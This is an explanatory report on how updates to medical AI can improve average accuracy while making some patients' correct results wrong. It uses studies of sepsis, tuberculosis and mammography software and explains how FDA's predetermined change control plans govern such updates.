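# Regulating updates to medical AI that help most patients and harm some

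## What an update to medical AI is, and how it can harm some patients

Medical AI is software that uses patterns in earlier patients' records to estimate something about a patient's health, such as whether a scan shows a tumor. To update it, a developer gathers more data, retrains the model (the part of the software that makes the estimate) and replaces the version hospitals are using. Regulators also call an update a "modification" or "change".

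The common argument for updating a medical AI is that the new version gives correct answers for more patients overall. But it usually also gives wrong answers for some patients whom the old version got right, leaving them worse off. These patients may have nothing in common, or most of them may share a hospital, an age group or a type of scanner.

### When software counts as a medical device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates only some health software as medical devices. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, explains which programs that help with medical decisions count as devices. A program is not regulated as a device if it meets all four of the following conditions. It must not analyze medical images or signals such as a heart trace. It must work from ordinary medical information, like a lab result or a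 treatment guideline. It must give its recommendations to a health professional. The professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

A program that fails any of the four is a device. Software that marks a suspicious nodule on a CT scan fails the first. Software that advises patients or their caregivers fails the third. FDA also lists as a device any program that reads a patient's record and warns of a life-threatening condition such as sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Nobody has time to check the reasoning behind such a warning. Urgency alone can determine whether FDA oversees a tool. FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a tool that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from blood pressure, smoking and a few other facts, but it does intend to oversee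 the same tool if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

The maker of a device generally has to ask the regulator for permission to sell it for a stated medical purpose, called the intended use. This request is called a marketing submission. A significant change to the device can require another submission, unless the regulator has already authorized a plan that covers the change.

### Locked, adaptive and continuously learning models

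A locked model always gives the same output for the same input, and using it does not change it. FDA noted in a 2019 discussion paper that the AI software it had allowed onto the market until then was typically locked. At the other extreme, a continuously learning model adjusts itself with each new case, so the same X-ray could come back "clear" on Monday and "suspicious" on Friday without anyone releasing an update.

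*Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026), by Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues at FDA, describes adaptive models as models that developers train in distinct stages, each of which produces a new version for the same task. The paper points out that this makes them practical to evaluate, because each change happens at a clear moment. The term is also used more broadly, and FDA's *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* gives "adaptive model" as a synonym for continual learning in general. The narrower meaning is more useful for updates because it guarantees an old version and a new version to run on the same patients.

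### Why developers change a model that works

Burgon and colleagues list the usual reasons for updating a model: a known change in its inputs, a drop in performance, a large stock of new training data, or better technology. The last two are opportunities to improve the model, but the first two are forced on the developer because a model has to work in circumstances that differ from those it learned from. Statisticians call this mismatch dataset shift.

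It has many sources, and most of them are mundane. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, collected examples:

- Equipment: one model for detecting hip fractures turned out to depend on particular scanner models and technicians.
- Records software: a routine update can alter the definition of a variable that the model takes as input.
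- Patients: a city hospital buys a group of rural practices, and a different population starts coming through the door.
- Medical practice: statins, which lower cholesterol, throw off the risk estimates of cardiovascular models.

None of these involves changing the model. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) explain in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* that locking a model prevents harmful updates, but its performance can then decline as the hospital around it changes.

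Unchanged models decay at very different rates. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, followed two models in live use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. One, which predicts readmission to hospital, performed steadily for about four years, with perhaps a slight drift in the last. The other predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts in the next 30 days. In its first year, staff had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 that number jumped to 136.

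The hospital had begun applying the second model to a much broader set of patients, and among the original population the figure was still 22. So an unchanged model can stay accurate for the people it was built for and be far less useful for everyone else. Davis and colleagues also warn of "fairness drift", in which performance declines faster for some groups of patients than for others, so a group can get worse results from an old version as well as from a new one.

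Burgon and colleagues deliberately produced this kind of decline. They simulated a gradual change in the population of patients having X-rays and retrained a model at four successive steps. Performance stayed roughly level when they retrained the whole model, but declined from step to step when they retrained only its final layer. Because this was a simulation with 300 test patients at each step, it is better evidence for the mechanism than for how fast performance would decline in a real hospital.

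### An update for 1,000 patients

Two versions of a model can be compared by their sensitivity, the share of ill patients correctly flagged, and their specificity, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared. Many models produce a risk score, and the hospital picks a cutoff above which the score triggers an alert. Lowering the cutoff raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. A third measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not depend on the cutoff. It is the probability that the model gives a random ill patient a higher score than a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

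All of these can describe a whole population or a subgroup, meaning a part of the population that shares an age band, a sex, a disease, a hospital or a scanner. They can't show how the result for one patient changes from the old version to the new. Flips describe that change. A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse.

In a hypothetical example, the old and new versions of a medical AI diagnose the same 1,000 patients, whose true diagnoses are known. The old version gets 850 right and the new version 880. The patients belong to a large group of 900 and a small group of 100.

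| | Patients | Old version right | New version right | Positive flips | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | 900 | 770 | 810 | 55 | 15 |
| Small group | 100 | 80 | 70 | 5 | 15 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 850 | 880 | 60 | 30 |

The update raises accuracy from 85% to 88%, and a developer could truthfully advertise that. But of the 1,000 patients, 60 gained a correct answer and 30 lost one, for a net gain of 30. The update changes nothing for the other 910, because both versions are right about 820 of them and wrong about 90.

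The first harm is to the 30 patients who would have had a correct answer if the hospital had not updated the software. The better results for 60 other patients do not help them. Each negative flip removes a protection that was there before, though it may not injure the patient, because a doctor may overrule the software or a second test may catch the error. The patient gets only the new version's answer, so nobody at the bedside can see that the old version would have been right.

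The small group suffers a second harm, because its accuracy falls from 80% to 70% while the large group's rises from about 86% to 90%. The small group has a tenth of the patients but half of the negative flips. Its negative flip rate, the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version gets wrong, is almost 19% (15 of 80), compared with about 2% (15 of 770) in the large group. The first harm can occur without the second. If the 30 negative flips and 60 positive ones had been spread evenly across all 1,000 patients, both groups' accuracy would have improved, but 30 patients would still have lost a correct answer.

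The third harm comes from a change in the kinds of errors the AI makes. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 patients are ill, some in each group. The old version flags 170 of them and clears 680 of the 800 healthy patients, so it is right 850 times, with sensitivity and specificity both at 85%. The new version flags 160 ill patients and clears 720 healthy ones, so it is right 880 times. False alarms fall from 120 to 80, but missed illnesses rise from 30 to 40. Accuracy weights the two errors equally. If missing one illness is worse than raising four false alarms, as is very plausible for a fast-moving infection, the update does more harm than good even though the new version is more accurate.

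### Why keeping the old version is not automatically safe

The first sepsis model from Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health record software, is a good reason for hospitals not to simply leave working software alone. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a regression model with static coefficients, meaning that the weight on each input never changed.

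Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's health system, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At the alert cutoff they examined, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%) and raised alerts for 6,971 hospitalizations. Those counts imply a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of about 83%. About one in eight of the hospitalizations with alerts involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, well below what Epic had reported.

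Part of that gap comes from a dispute over what the model should predict. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined the onset of sepsis from billing codes, which he considers imprecise and of little clinical meaning. Results also differed between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the model found AUROCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

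The Michigan data run from December 2018 to October 2019, soon after the model's release, so they show a model that was already poor for this hospital's patients, rather than a good model that got worse over time. It would have stayed poor until someone replaced it.

In April 2020 the University of Michigan turned off the model's alerts after nurses reported getting too many. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the hospital committee responsible, attribute the excess to dataset shift, because COVID-19 had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found the same surge elsewhere. Between the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, the share of patients triggering an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose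 by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

That study did not measure accuracy. Hospitals had canceled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and some of the extra alarms may have been right. The burden on staff clearly grew, but it is harder to say whether the model also became less accurate.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can tune to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions across 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 by site, and the new one's from 0.82 to 0.92. When the cutoffs were set so that each version caught 60% of sepsis cases, 7% to 14% of the old version's alerts were correct, compared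 with 13% to 26% of the new version's. The new version did better at every site and at every cutoff. More than 100 health care organizations were still using the old version in August 2025, and these figures suggest their patients were probably worse off as a result.

Even so, this comparison doesn't show how many flips occurred. The hospitals ran the old version silently in the background, so both versions scored the same patients, but Wong, Currey and colleagues report results for whole populations rather than patient by patient. If two versions each catch 60% of sepsis cases, they may miss different people, so the share of sepsis patients whom the old version caught and the new one missed could be anywhere from zero to 40%. The true figure is probably far below 40%, since both versions draw on much the same hospital records, but it can't be calculated from an AUROC.

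## Why retraining turns some correct answers into wrong ones

A developer can't retrain a model for one kind of patient without affecting its answers for others, because all the answers come from the same numbers, called weights. Retraining adjusts the weights to reduce the average error on the training data, and it doesn't protect answers that were already correct. Whether a patient's correct answer stays correct depends on the new training data, the cutoff, the definition of a correct answer, and chance.

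### Forgetting earlier patients

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on new data. It takes less computation than training a new model from scratch, but the model can lose much of what it learned from the old data. Researchers call this loss forgetting.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating AI Adaptation*, measured this with models that check chest X-rays for pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The images came from Stanford Health Care in California, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland. For each hospital, they trained five copies of DenseNet-121, a standard image-recognition network, that differed only in the random choices made during training, and averaged their predictions. They then fine-tuned each hospital's model on 5,000 cases from one of the other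 hospitals and tested it on cases from both.

In all six pairings, AUROC rose at the second hospital, by 0.075 on average. In all six it fell at the original hospital, by 0.176 on average and by up to 0.268. The largest loss was the Boston model's:

| Boston model fine-tuned on cases from | AUROC at that hospital, before and after | AUROC in Boston, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 0.799 → 0.821 | 0.878 → 0.717 |
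| NIH | 0.782 → 0.850 | 0.878 → 0.610 |

After fine-tuning on NIH cases, the model ranked the ill patient above the healthy one in 61% of Boston pairs, down from about 88%. So at least 27% of Boston pairs went from the right order to the wrong one. In five of the six hospital pairings, ranking accuracy fell more at the original hospital than it rose at the second.

Chance does not explain losses of this size. Single models that differed only in their random seed varied by up to 0.056, about a third of the average loss. That variation could explain the smallest gain, 0.012.

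The crude method of fine-tuning probably explains many of the new errors. Wu and colleagues updated every weight for a fixed number of steps and used no images from the original hospital, so the training did not penalize new errors there. They point out that freezing some of the network's layers or mixing the training data could change the outcome, but they tested neither. A manufacturer that still has its original data can avoid the worst of these errors. A hospital that buys a finished model and adapts it to its own patients usually doesn't have that data, so it is closer to the situation in the experiment. Wu and colleagues see their result as a challenge to approving one model for every site, but it is weak evidence for that because they did not try a model trained on two hospitals' combined data.

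Keeping the old data does not remove negative flips entirely. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026) studied adding new categories to an image model, using ordinary photographs. The new model trained on the old and new categories together. On the ImageNet photo collection, its error rate for the original categories was 28.4%, up from 25.6%, and it got wrong about 12% of the images that the old model had right. In a second setup, the new model's error rate for the original categories was 22.3%, lower than the old model's, but it still got wrong about 8% of the images that the old model had right.

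Their explanation is crowding. A model gives every category a score and picks the highest. With more categories, the right one leads the runner-up by a smaller margin, so a slight shift in scores can change the answer. Something similar could happen in medical devices, since the most common update Wu and colleagues found was adding a new task, such as detecting fractures in more parts of the body.

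### A changed mix of patients

Even without forgetting, a change in who supplies the training data can turn correct answers for one group into wrong ones. Suppose a hypothetical model reads X-rays from two hospitals and can't distinguish one hospital's images from the other's. At hospital A, a faint haze on the image means infection in 70% of cases. At hospital B, it means infection in only 20%, because an old scanner produces a similar haze.

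At first, 80% of the hazy training images come from hospital A. Overall, 60% of the hazy images show an infection, so the model flags every hazy image. The developer then adds images from hospital B until A supplies only 30% of the hazy images. Now 35% of them show an infection, so the new version clears every hazy image. Among 1,000 patients with haze in that new mix, 650 gain a correct answer and 350 lose one. The update is a clear improvement overall, but at hospital A, where nothing has changed, the share of patients with haze who get a correct answer falls from 70% to 30%.

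Tuberculosis screening is one of the few areas where outside researchers have checked for such losses in marketed products. The software scores each chest X-ray, and people who score above a cutoff get a sputum test. In *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays*, Qin, Barrett and colleagues (2022) ran old and new versions of two products, CAD4TB and qXR, on 12,890 X-rays from Dhaka. The new version of each product had a higher AUROC than the old one in every subgroup by age, sex, history of tuberculosis and source of referral. This is good evidence that an update need not leave a group worse off on average, though the study did not count flips.

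Results were less uniform when Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of a third product on 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City (*Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*). Most of the gain was among men aged 55 or over with past tuberculosis, for whom AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.72. None of the eight groups compared had a statistically significant loss. AUROC did fall from 0.90 to 0.81 among younger women with past tuberculosis, but only three of the 54 women in that group were ill, which is too few to tell whether the update harmed such women.

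A gain in one population may also not appear in another. From version 6 to version 7, CAD4TB's AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.90 in Dhaka, where every participant had symptoms. Fehr, Gunda and colleagues (2023), in *CAD4TB software updates*, compared the same two versions in a rural South African district, where they had invited the general population for screening. The AUROC there went from 0.79 to 0.80, a difference that chance could easily explain.

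### A cutoff that no longer fits

An update can change what a score means while the hospital keeps its old cutoff. In the comparison by Codlin and colleagues, the older version at a cutoff of 0.217 flagged 253 of the 280 people with tuberculosis and cleared 1,113 of the 2,428 without it. The newer version gives higher scores, with a median of 0.61 instead of 0.35. At the same cutoff, it flagged 270 people with tuberculosis, a net gain of 17, but cleared only 560 people without it. At least 553 people without tuberculosis therefore went from a correct result to a wrong one, and the program would have needed 36% more sputum tests. When the researchers raised the cutoff to 0.480, the newer version flagged 253 people with tuberculosis and cleared 1,048 without it, close to the older version's results.

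By contrast, Fehr and colleagues found that at a cutoff of 40, version 6 of CAD4TB caught 88.9% of tuberculosis cases and version 7 caught only 66.7%. Of the 99 people with confirmed tuberculosis, at least 22 would have lost their referral for a sputum test if the screening program had installed the update without changing the cutoff.

If an update stretches or shifts the scores but keeps patients in the same order, higher scores can turn correct answers into wrong ones only for healthy people, and lower scores only for ill people. Adjusting the cutoff restores every original answer without retraining, so this cause is the easiest to fix if someone notices it.

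The scale can also move when the AI hasn't changed. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, a software upgrade to mammography machines tripled the share of women a commercial AI would have called back for more tests. Adjusting the AI's cutoff reduced that share from 47.7% to 13.0%. Google's mammography AI also needed a new cutoff when researchers ran it on live cases at 12 British sites, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

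### Changed reference labels

A model learns from labeled examples, and labeling involves choices. Radiologists often write that a finding is possible rather than present. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained on a public set of chest X-rays, following a convention that counts possible fluid in the lungs as illness but a possibly enlarged heart as healthy. A developer who reversed that convention for the next version would get different answers for borderline images of the same patients.

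Labels also determine what counts as a flip. Fehr and colleagues counted a person as having tuberculosis if either a genetic test or a laboratory culture was positive. Codlin and colleagues used only the genetic test, which can stay positive for years after successful treatment. About a third of their participants had had tuberculosis before, so a version that correctly cleared a cured patient could have been marked wrong. With a different reference test, the same two versions would have a different number of negative flips, even though their answers stayed the same.

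This also complicates the pneumothorax experiment, because the three hospitals differ in how they report findings as well as in patients and equipment. Some of the performance loss at the original hospital may come from the model learning the second hospital's labeling practices rather than getting worse at recognizing a pneumothorax.

Outsiders usually can't check whether an update to a marketed product changed the reference standard, because manufacturers treat such details as trade secrets. Fehr and colleagues mention that such a change could call for a new cutoff.

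### Chance differences between training runs

Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order in which the network sees the examples. Two runs on the same data with different random seeds usually reach about the same accuracy, but their answers differ for some patients.

Lockfisch and colleagues trained 1,500 models on five kinds of medical image. For each combination of image type and network, they trained 50 models that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. Among the 1,000 models in the main experiments, a cautious test of overall accuracy distinguished only two from the best in their batch, though a test that compares two models case by case distinguished many more. The share of cases on which the 50 models did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one network on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasounds, which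 had only 546 training images.

Other studies have also found that retraining a model on the same data can change its predictions for individual patients. In *Individual predictions matter*, Zech, Forde and Littman (2019) retrained a well-known chest X-ray model 50 times, changing only the order of the training images. For a given X-ray and finding, the highest of the 50 predicted probabilities was typically about 12 times the lowest. In *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning*, Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues (2022) trained models repeatedly on the same health records. Predictions for individual patients differed significantly between runs, while overall performance stayed stable.

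How often this changes a decision depends on the cutoff. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, retrained models 100 times and calculated a decision flip rate for each patient, meaning the share of pairs of runs that disagree about that patient. If *k* of *B* runs flag the patient, the rate is

2*k*(*B* − *k*) / (*B*(*B* − 1)).

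If 90 of 100 runs flag a patient, that patient's flip rate is 18%, and if 50 do, it is about 51%. On data from a heart attack trial in which 7% of patients died within 30 days, the neural networks' risk estimates varied most for high-risk patients. Few decisions about those patients flipped, because their estimates stayed above the cutoff, which was also about 7%. The flips were concentrated among patients near the cutoff.

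An actual update usually brings new training patients as well as a new seed, which adds more variation. In simulated data with 500 training patients, the estimates from Miller and Blume's larger network for a medium-risk patient spread over 49 percentage points when each run drew new patients from the same population, compared with about 14 points when only the seed changed. With 5,000 training patients, drawing new ones gave a spread of 15 points. Logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, did not vary with the seed when they used a standard fitting procedure with no random steps. It was about as accurate as the networks in their tests, so some of this instability comes from the developers' choice of model.

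These measurements are a serious problem for a rule that allows no negative flips. Lockfisch and colleagues cite a result that two training runs of a well-calibrated model disagree on about as many cases as one run gets wrong. Suppose the old version in the earlier example, which was right for 850 of 1,000 patients, is retrained on the same data with a new seed. The two runs should disagree on about 150 patients. If the diagnosis is yes-or-no, exactly one run is right whenever they disagree, so at equal accuracy about 75 patients lose a correct answer and 75 gain one. Changing only the seed therefore produces about 75 negative flips, which is a negative flip rate of almost 9% and two and a half times the 30 negative flips in the hypothetical update.

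A no-flip rule would therefore effectively ban retraining most neural networks. Worse, it would reward developers for testing on few patients. If a model is right 99% of the time, retraining it with a new seed would change the answer from right to wrong for about 5 patients in 1,000. A test on 1,000 patients would almost certainly reveal at least one of these flips, but a test on 100 would show none about 60% of the time.

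A more sensible rule would compare an update's flips with the number produced by retraining with only a new random seed. This comparison helps separate chance from other causes. Flips within that baseline can still harm patients, and developers can reduce them, for instance by averaging several models. When accuracy stays the same, chance should produce about as many gains as losses. The small group in the earlier example had 15 losses and 5 gains, which suggests that chance was not the only cause.

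### Two mammography products across versions

The best evidence on flips in a marketed product comes from Norway. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara, which scores mammograms from 1 to 10, on the same 117,709 past screening examinations. AUROC rose from 0.908 to 0.928. The researchers also counted how many cancers gained or lost the top score, separately for cancers found at screening and for "interval" cancers, mostly diagnosed within two years of a negative screening.

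| | Top score, version 1.7 | Lost it | Gained it | Top score, version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at screening (737) | 642 | 11 | 58 | 689 |
| Interval cancers (200) | 90 | 24 | 23 | 89 |

If the top score counts as the correct answer for a cancer, the negative flip rate was under 2% for cancers found at screening and 27% for interval cancers. The rate for interval cancers is more worrying because radiologists most need help with those. Two radiologists had independently read 20 of the 24 mammograms as normal. A new cutoff can't be the whole explanation, because version 2.1 gave the top score to slightly more examinations than version 1.7 did, and lowering the cutoff alone would not have removed the top score from any cancer.

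The comparison shows that an update to a widely sold product can improve average performance while losing a substantial share of the hardest cases that the old version caught. However, no woman's care depended on these scores, and a top score is not a diagnosis. Larsen and colleagues found no obvious explanation in the tumors for the lost top scores. Six of the 10 invasive cancers found at screening that lost the top score were of the highest grade, compared with about a quarter of those that kept it, but 10 tumors are too few to establish a pattern.

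More is known about the changes to Celsus, a Russian mammography product, but less about the patients. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues, 2025) followed the product through five versions in Moscow. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes it.

| Version | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
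| 0.14 | 0.73 | 62% | 84% |
| 0.15 | 0.81 | 68% | 84% |
| 0.16 | 0.91 | 84% | 86% |
| 0.17 | 0.94 | 92% | 78% |
| 0.18 | 0.91 | 85% | 93% |

The test set had 100 women, half of them with signs of disease. AUROC rose from version 0.16 to 0.17, but each version was right about 85 women. Version 0.17 caught four more of the ill women and cleared four fewer of the healthy ones, so it misclassified at least four healthy women whom version 0.16 had classified correctly. The developer had added new findings, enlarged the training data and replaced the network's architecture, and the testers chose a new cutoff for each version. Any of these changes could have caused the new errors, and so could chance, because the test set was so small.

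Changed labels can also make correct answers count as wrong. An expert radiologist scored a sample of the software's live results every month, and the score dropped in months 15 and 16. Vasilev and colleagues attribute the drop to a change of radiologist in month 15. But version 0.17 also went live that month, so the update could equally have caused it.

Of the five comparisons here between versions of marketed devices, three on tuberculosis and two on mammography, only the Norwegian one counts individual gains and losses. None reports negative flips by age, sex or hospital, so these studies don't show whether the patients who lost a correct answer mostly belonged to the same groups.

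## Which updates US rules let a manufacturer make without a new review

A manufacturer can change an authorized device without asking FDA again if the change is too small to need permission, or if FDA has already agreed to it in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Retraining a model often doesn't meet the first condition, so the plan is the more important route for medical AI.

### The default: a significant change needs a new submission

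Devices reach the US market by three main routes. On the 510(k) route, the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. The De Novo route is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. Premarket approval (PMA), the most demanding route, is for the riskiest devices.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) summarizes when a change to an authorized device requires a new submission. A 510(k) device needs one if the change could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, or is a major change to its intended use. The threshold is lower for a PMA device, which generally needs one for any change that affects safety or effectiveness.

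The manufacturer makes this judgment itself. If it decides that a change is minor, it documents the change in its own records and releases it. But "significantly affect" covers improvements as well as losses. For example, FDA says that retraining a patient monitor to give fewer false alarms would normally need a submission. The hypothetical update that raised accuracy from 85% to 88% would probably need one too, and an FDA reviewer could then ask about the small group for whom accuracy fell.

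A new review delays an update. Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues note in *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2025) that authorizing an AI device sometimes takes more than a year. A manufacturer that retrains annually could still be waiting for permission to release one version when the next is ready.

### From a 2019 proposal to section 515C

In a 2019 discussion paper, FDA proposed that a manufacturer describe its future changes in advance, so that FDA could review the description once instead of reviewing each change. Congress wrote the idea into law in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which governs medical devices.

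Under section 515C, a manufacturer doesn't need a new 510(k) or a PMA supplement for a change consistent with a plan FDA has cleared or approved. The change must keep the device within its intended use, and a 510(k) device must remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* adds that an approved device must remain safe and effective. FDA may, but need not, write performance requirements into a plan or require the manufacturer to notify people if the changed device doesn't work as intended.

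The section applies to devices in general, including those without AI. FDA wrote its AI guidance first. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists separate guidance for all medical devices among the documents FDA planned to finalize in 2026. The AI guidance began as a 2023 draft about machine learning. According to RAPS (2024), the news service of the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, the final version of December 2024 extended it to AI more generally and added a section on tracking a plan's versions.

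Guidance does not bind manufacturers. They can propose another approach, but FDA must agree to it. FDA authorizes a plan only as part of authorizing a device, and it must be satisfied with every change in the plan. If FDA is not satisfied, it can authorize the device once the manufacturer withdraws the plan.

### What the August 2025 reissue changed

FDA reissued the guidance on August 18, 2025, and the framework appears to be the same. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the reissued guidance explains what a plan must include, how FDA reviews it on each of the three routes, and when a change still needs a new submission. The known difference, reported in *RA/QA News Roll* (The FDA Group, 2025), is that FDA removed references to the Biden administration's AI policy.

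In the December 2024 text, FDA took its definitions of AI and machine learning from President Biden's 2023 executive order. It also endorsed the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which includes protection against algorithmic discrimination. In a footnote citing the *Blueprint*, FDA recommended that manufacturers consider a long list of patient characteristics, including religion, disability and veteran status.

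Other passages on bias did not depend on the *Blueprint*. FDA wanted training and test data to represent the intended patients by race, ethnicity, disease severity, sex and age. It also asked whether the data would include enough people from "intersectional" groups, such as older women of a particular ethnicity, and how the manufacturer would deal with biases from past unequal access to treatment.

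The FDA Group does not say whether FDA kept these passages. FDA has cut similar material elsewhere. RAPS (2026) reports that in March 2025 the agency reissued guidance on sex-specific data in device studies after removing content related to diversity, equity and inclusion.

The 2024 passages showed manufacturers what questions to expect from FDA. Removing them would make it easier to submit a plan that tests only the whole population. But even in full, they set no limit on how much worse a group's results could get, so keeping them would not guarantee that a plan protects any particular group.

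The current version of FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) appears to be the one from August 2025, the date on its web page. Reports of a further revision in February 2026 may come from confusion with a different document. A new regulation on manufacturers' quality systems took effect on February 2, 2026, and two days later FDA reissued its cybersecurity guidance to match, as Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR*. FDA had promised in 2024 to update the references in its guidance on change control plans for the same reason, but such an update would not alter which changes a plan can cover.

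### The three parts of a plan

In the December 2024 version, FDA divides a plan into a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. One of its hypothetical examples is a hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms.

The description of modifications lists the planned changes and the performance each should reach. For the monitor, the false alarm rate must fall by a statistically significant amount, and sensitivity must not fall below the original device's by more than the non-inferiority margin, which is the largest acceptable loss. FDA recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test.

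The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will make and check those changes, including how it will collect and label new data, retrain and test the model, and deliver the update to users. It also sets the acceptance criteria, which are the results an update must achieve before release. FDA asks which high-risk subgroups the testing needs to evaluate, but the manufacturer proposes the answer.

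In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of unintended bias. The manufacturer has to consider the changes individually and then together, since changes that are harmless separately may interact.

If the retrained monitor performed like the new version in the earlier example with 200 ill and 800 healthy patients, false alarms would fall from 120 to 80 and sensitivity from 85% to 80%. This update would fail with a margin of 3 percentage points, but it could pass with a margin of 10 if the test included enough patients to rule out a true loss of more than 10 points.

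The main weakness of approving changes in advance is that FDA has to accept or reject the margin before anyone knows that an update will avoid 40 false alarms but miss 10 more illnesses. The reviewer sees only a limit on the harm, so it has to be a limit the reviewer would accept even if an update came close to it. A limit on overall sensitivity also does not prevent a larger loss of sensitivity in a small group.

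### Which changes a plan can cover

FDA lists three types of change that may be suitable. The first is an improvement in measured performance, usually from retraining on new data of the same kind. The second is a change in the model's inputs, such as accepting images from another make of scanner or adding the patient's age. The third is a limited change in how the device is used, such as use in a specific subgroup of the original population after training on more data from that subgroup.

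FDA's hypothetical examples show where the boundary lies:

| Device | Allowed under its plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity within the margin | Predicting instability before it begins |
| Skin lesion software | Use on phones whose cameras meet a set standard | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or by patients themselves |
| Shoulder ultrasound assistant | Higher sensitivity and specificity | A claim of better performance in some children |
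| Feeding tube X-ray software | Higher sensitivity, and use with more X-ray machines | Detecting pneumothorax as well |
| Cancer imaging system | Faster detection, with accuracy above a set level | Use in patients outside the intended population |

In the ultrasound example, the device is already intended for both children and adults, but the manufacturer can't advertise better results for some of the children without a new submission to FDA, because the plan didn't mention that claim. If the same update had made results worse for those children, it could still have met the plan's goal of higher overall sensitivity and specificity, and FDA might not have learned about the worse results.

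FDA warns that the examples are only summaries and that a real plan should have much more detail. Still, none of the examples includes an acceptance criterion for a group of patients the update is not meant to help.

A plan also helps little with the kind of update manufacturers report most often. Of the 101 devices with a reported update in the study by Wu and colleagues, 55 gained a new or additional prediction task. A new task, like the pneumothorax feature in the table, usually changes what the device is for, so it would probably need a submission anyway.

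### Automatic and local updates

The plan must state whether each change will be made manually or automatically. A manual update involves some human input, review or decision. In an automatic update, which FDA also calls continuous learning, software changes the model without any of these. FDA is willing to consider plans for automatic updates, but it treats them as more complex and suggests that manufacturers limit how much the software can change the model.

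That caution is sensible because a person who reviews an update can notice a problem that nobody anticipated, such as a sudden drop in performance at one hospital. Without a reviewer, the acceptance criteria have to cover every serious problem in advance.

The plan must also state whether a change is global (the same for every device on the market) or local (different for particular hospitals or patients). For a local change, the manufacturer has to explain which local conditions justify it.

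Local updates could avoid much of the harm in Wu and colleagues' pneumothorax experiment, because the hospital that supplied the new cases could get the retrained version while the original hospital kept the old one. Wu and colleagues wrote that FDA's 510(k) rules did not allow retraining for individual sites at the time of the study. Every local version also needs its own test, often on far fewer patients than would be available to test a global version.

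### Failed tests and deviations

If an update fails an acceptance criterion, the manufacturer must record the failure and not release the update. FDA wants the plan to state this commitment. The manufacturer may repeat the test only if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan. A corrupted data file might be such a cause. But the manufacturer conducts the investigation, so it could use this exception to explain away a bad result.

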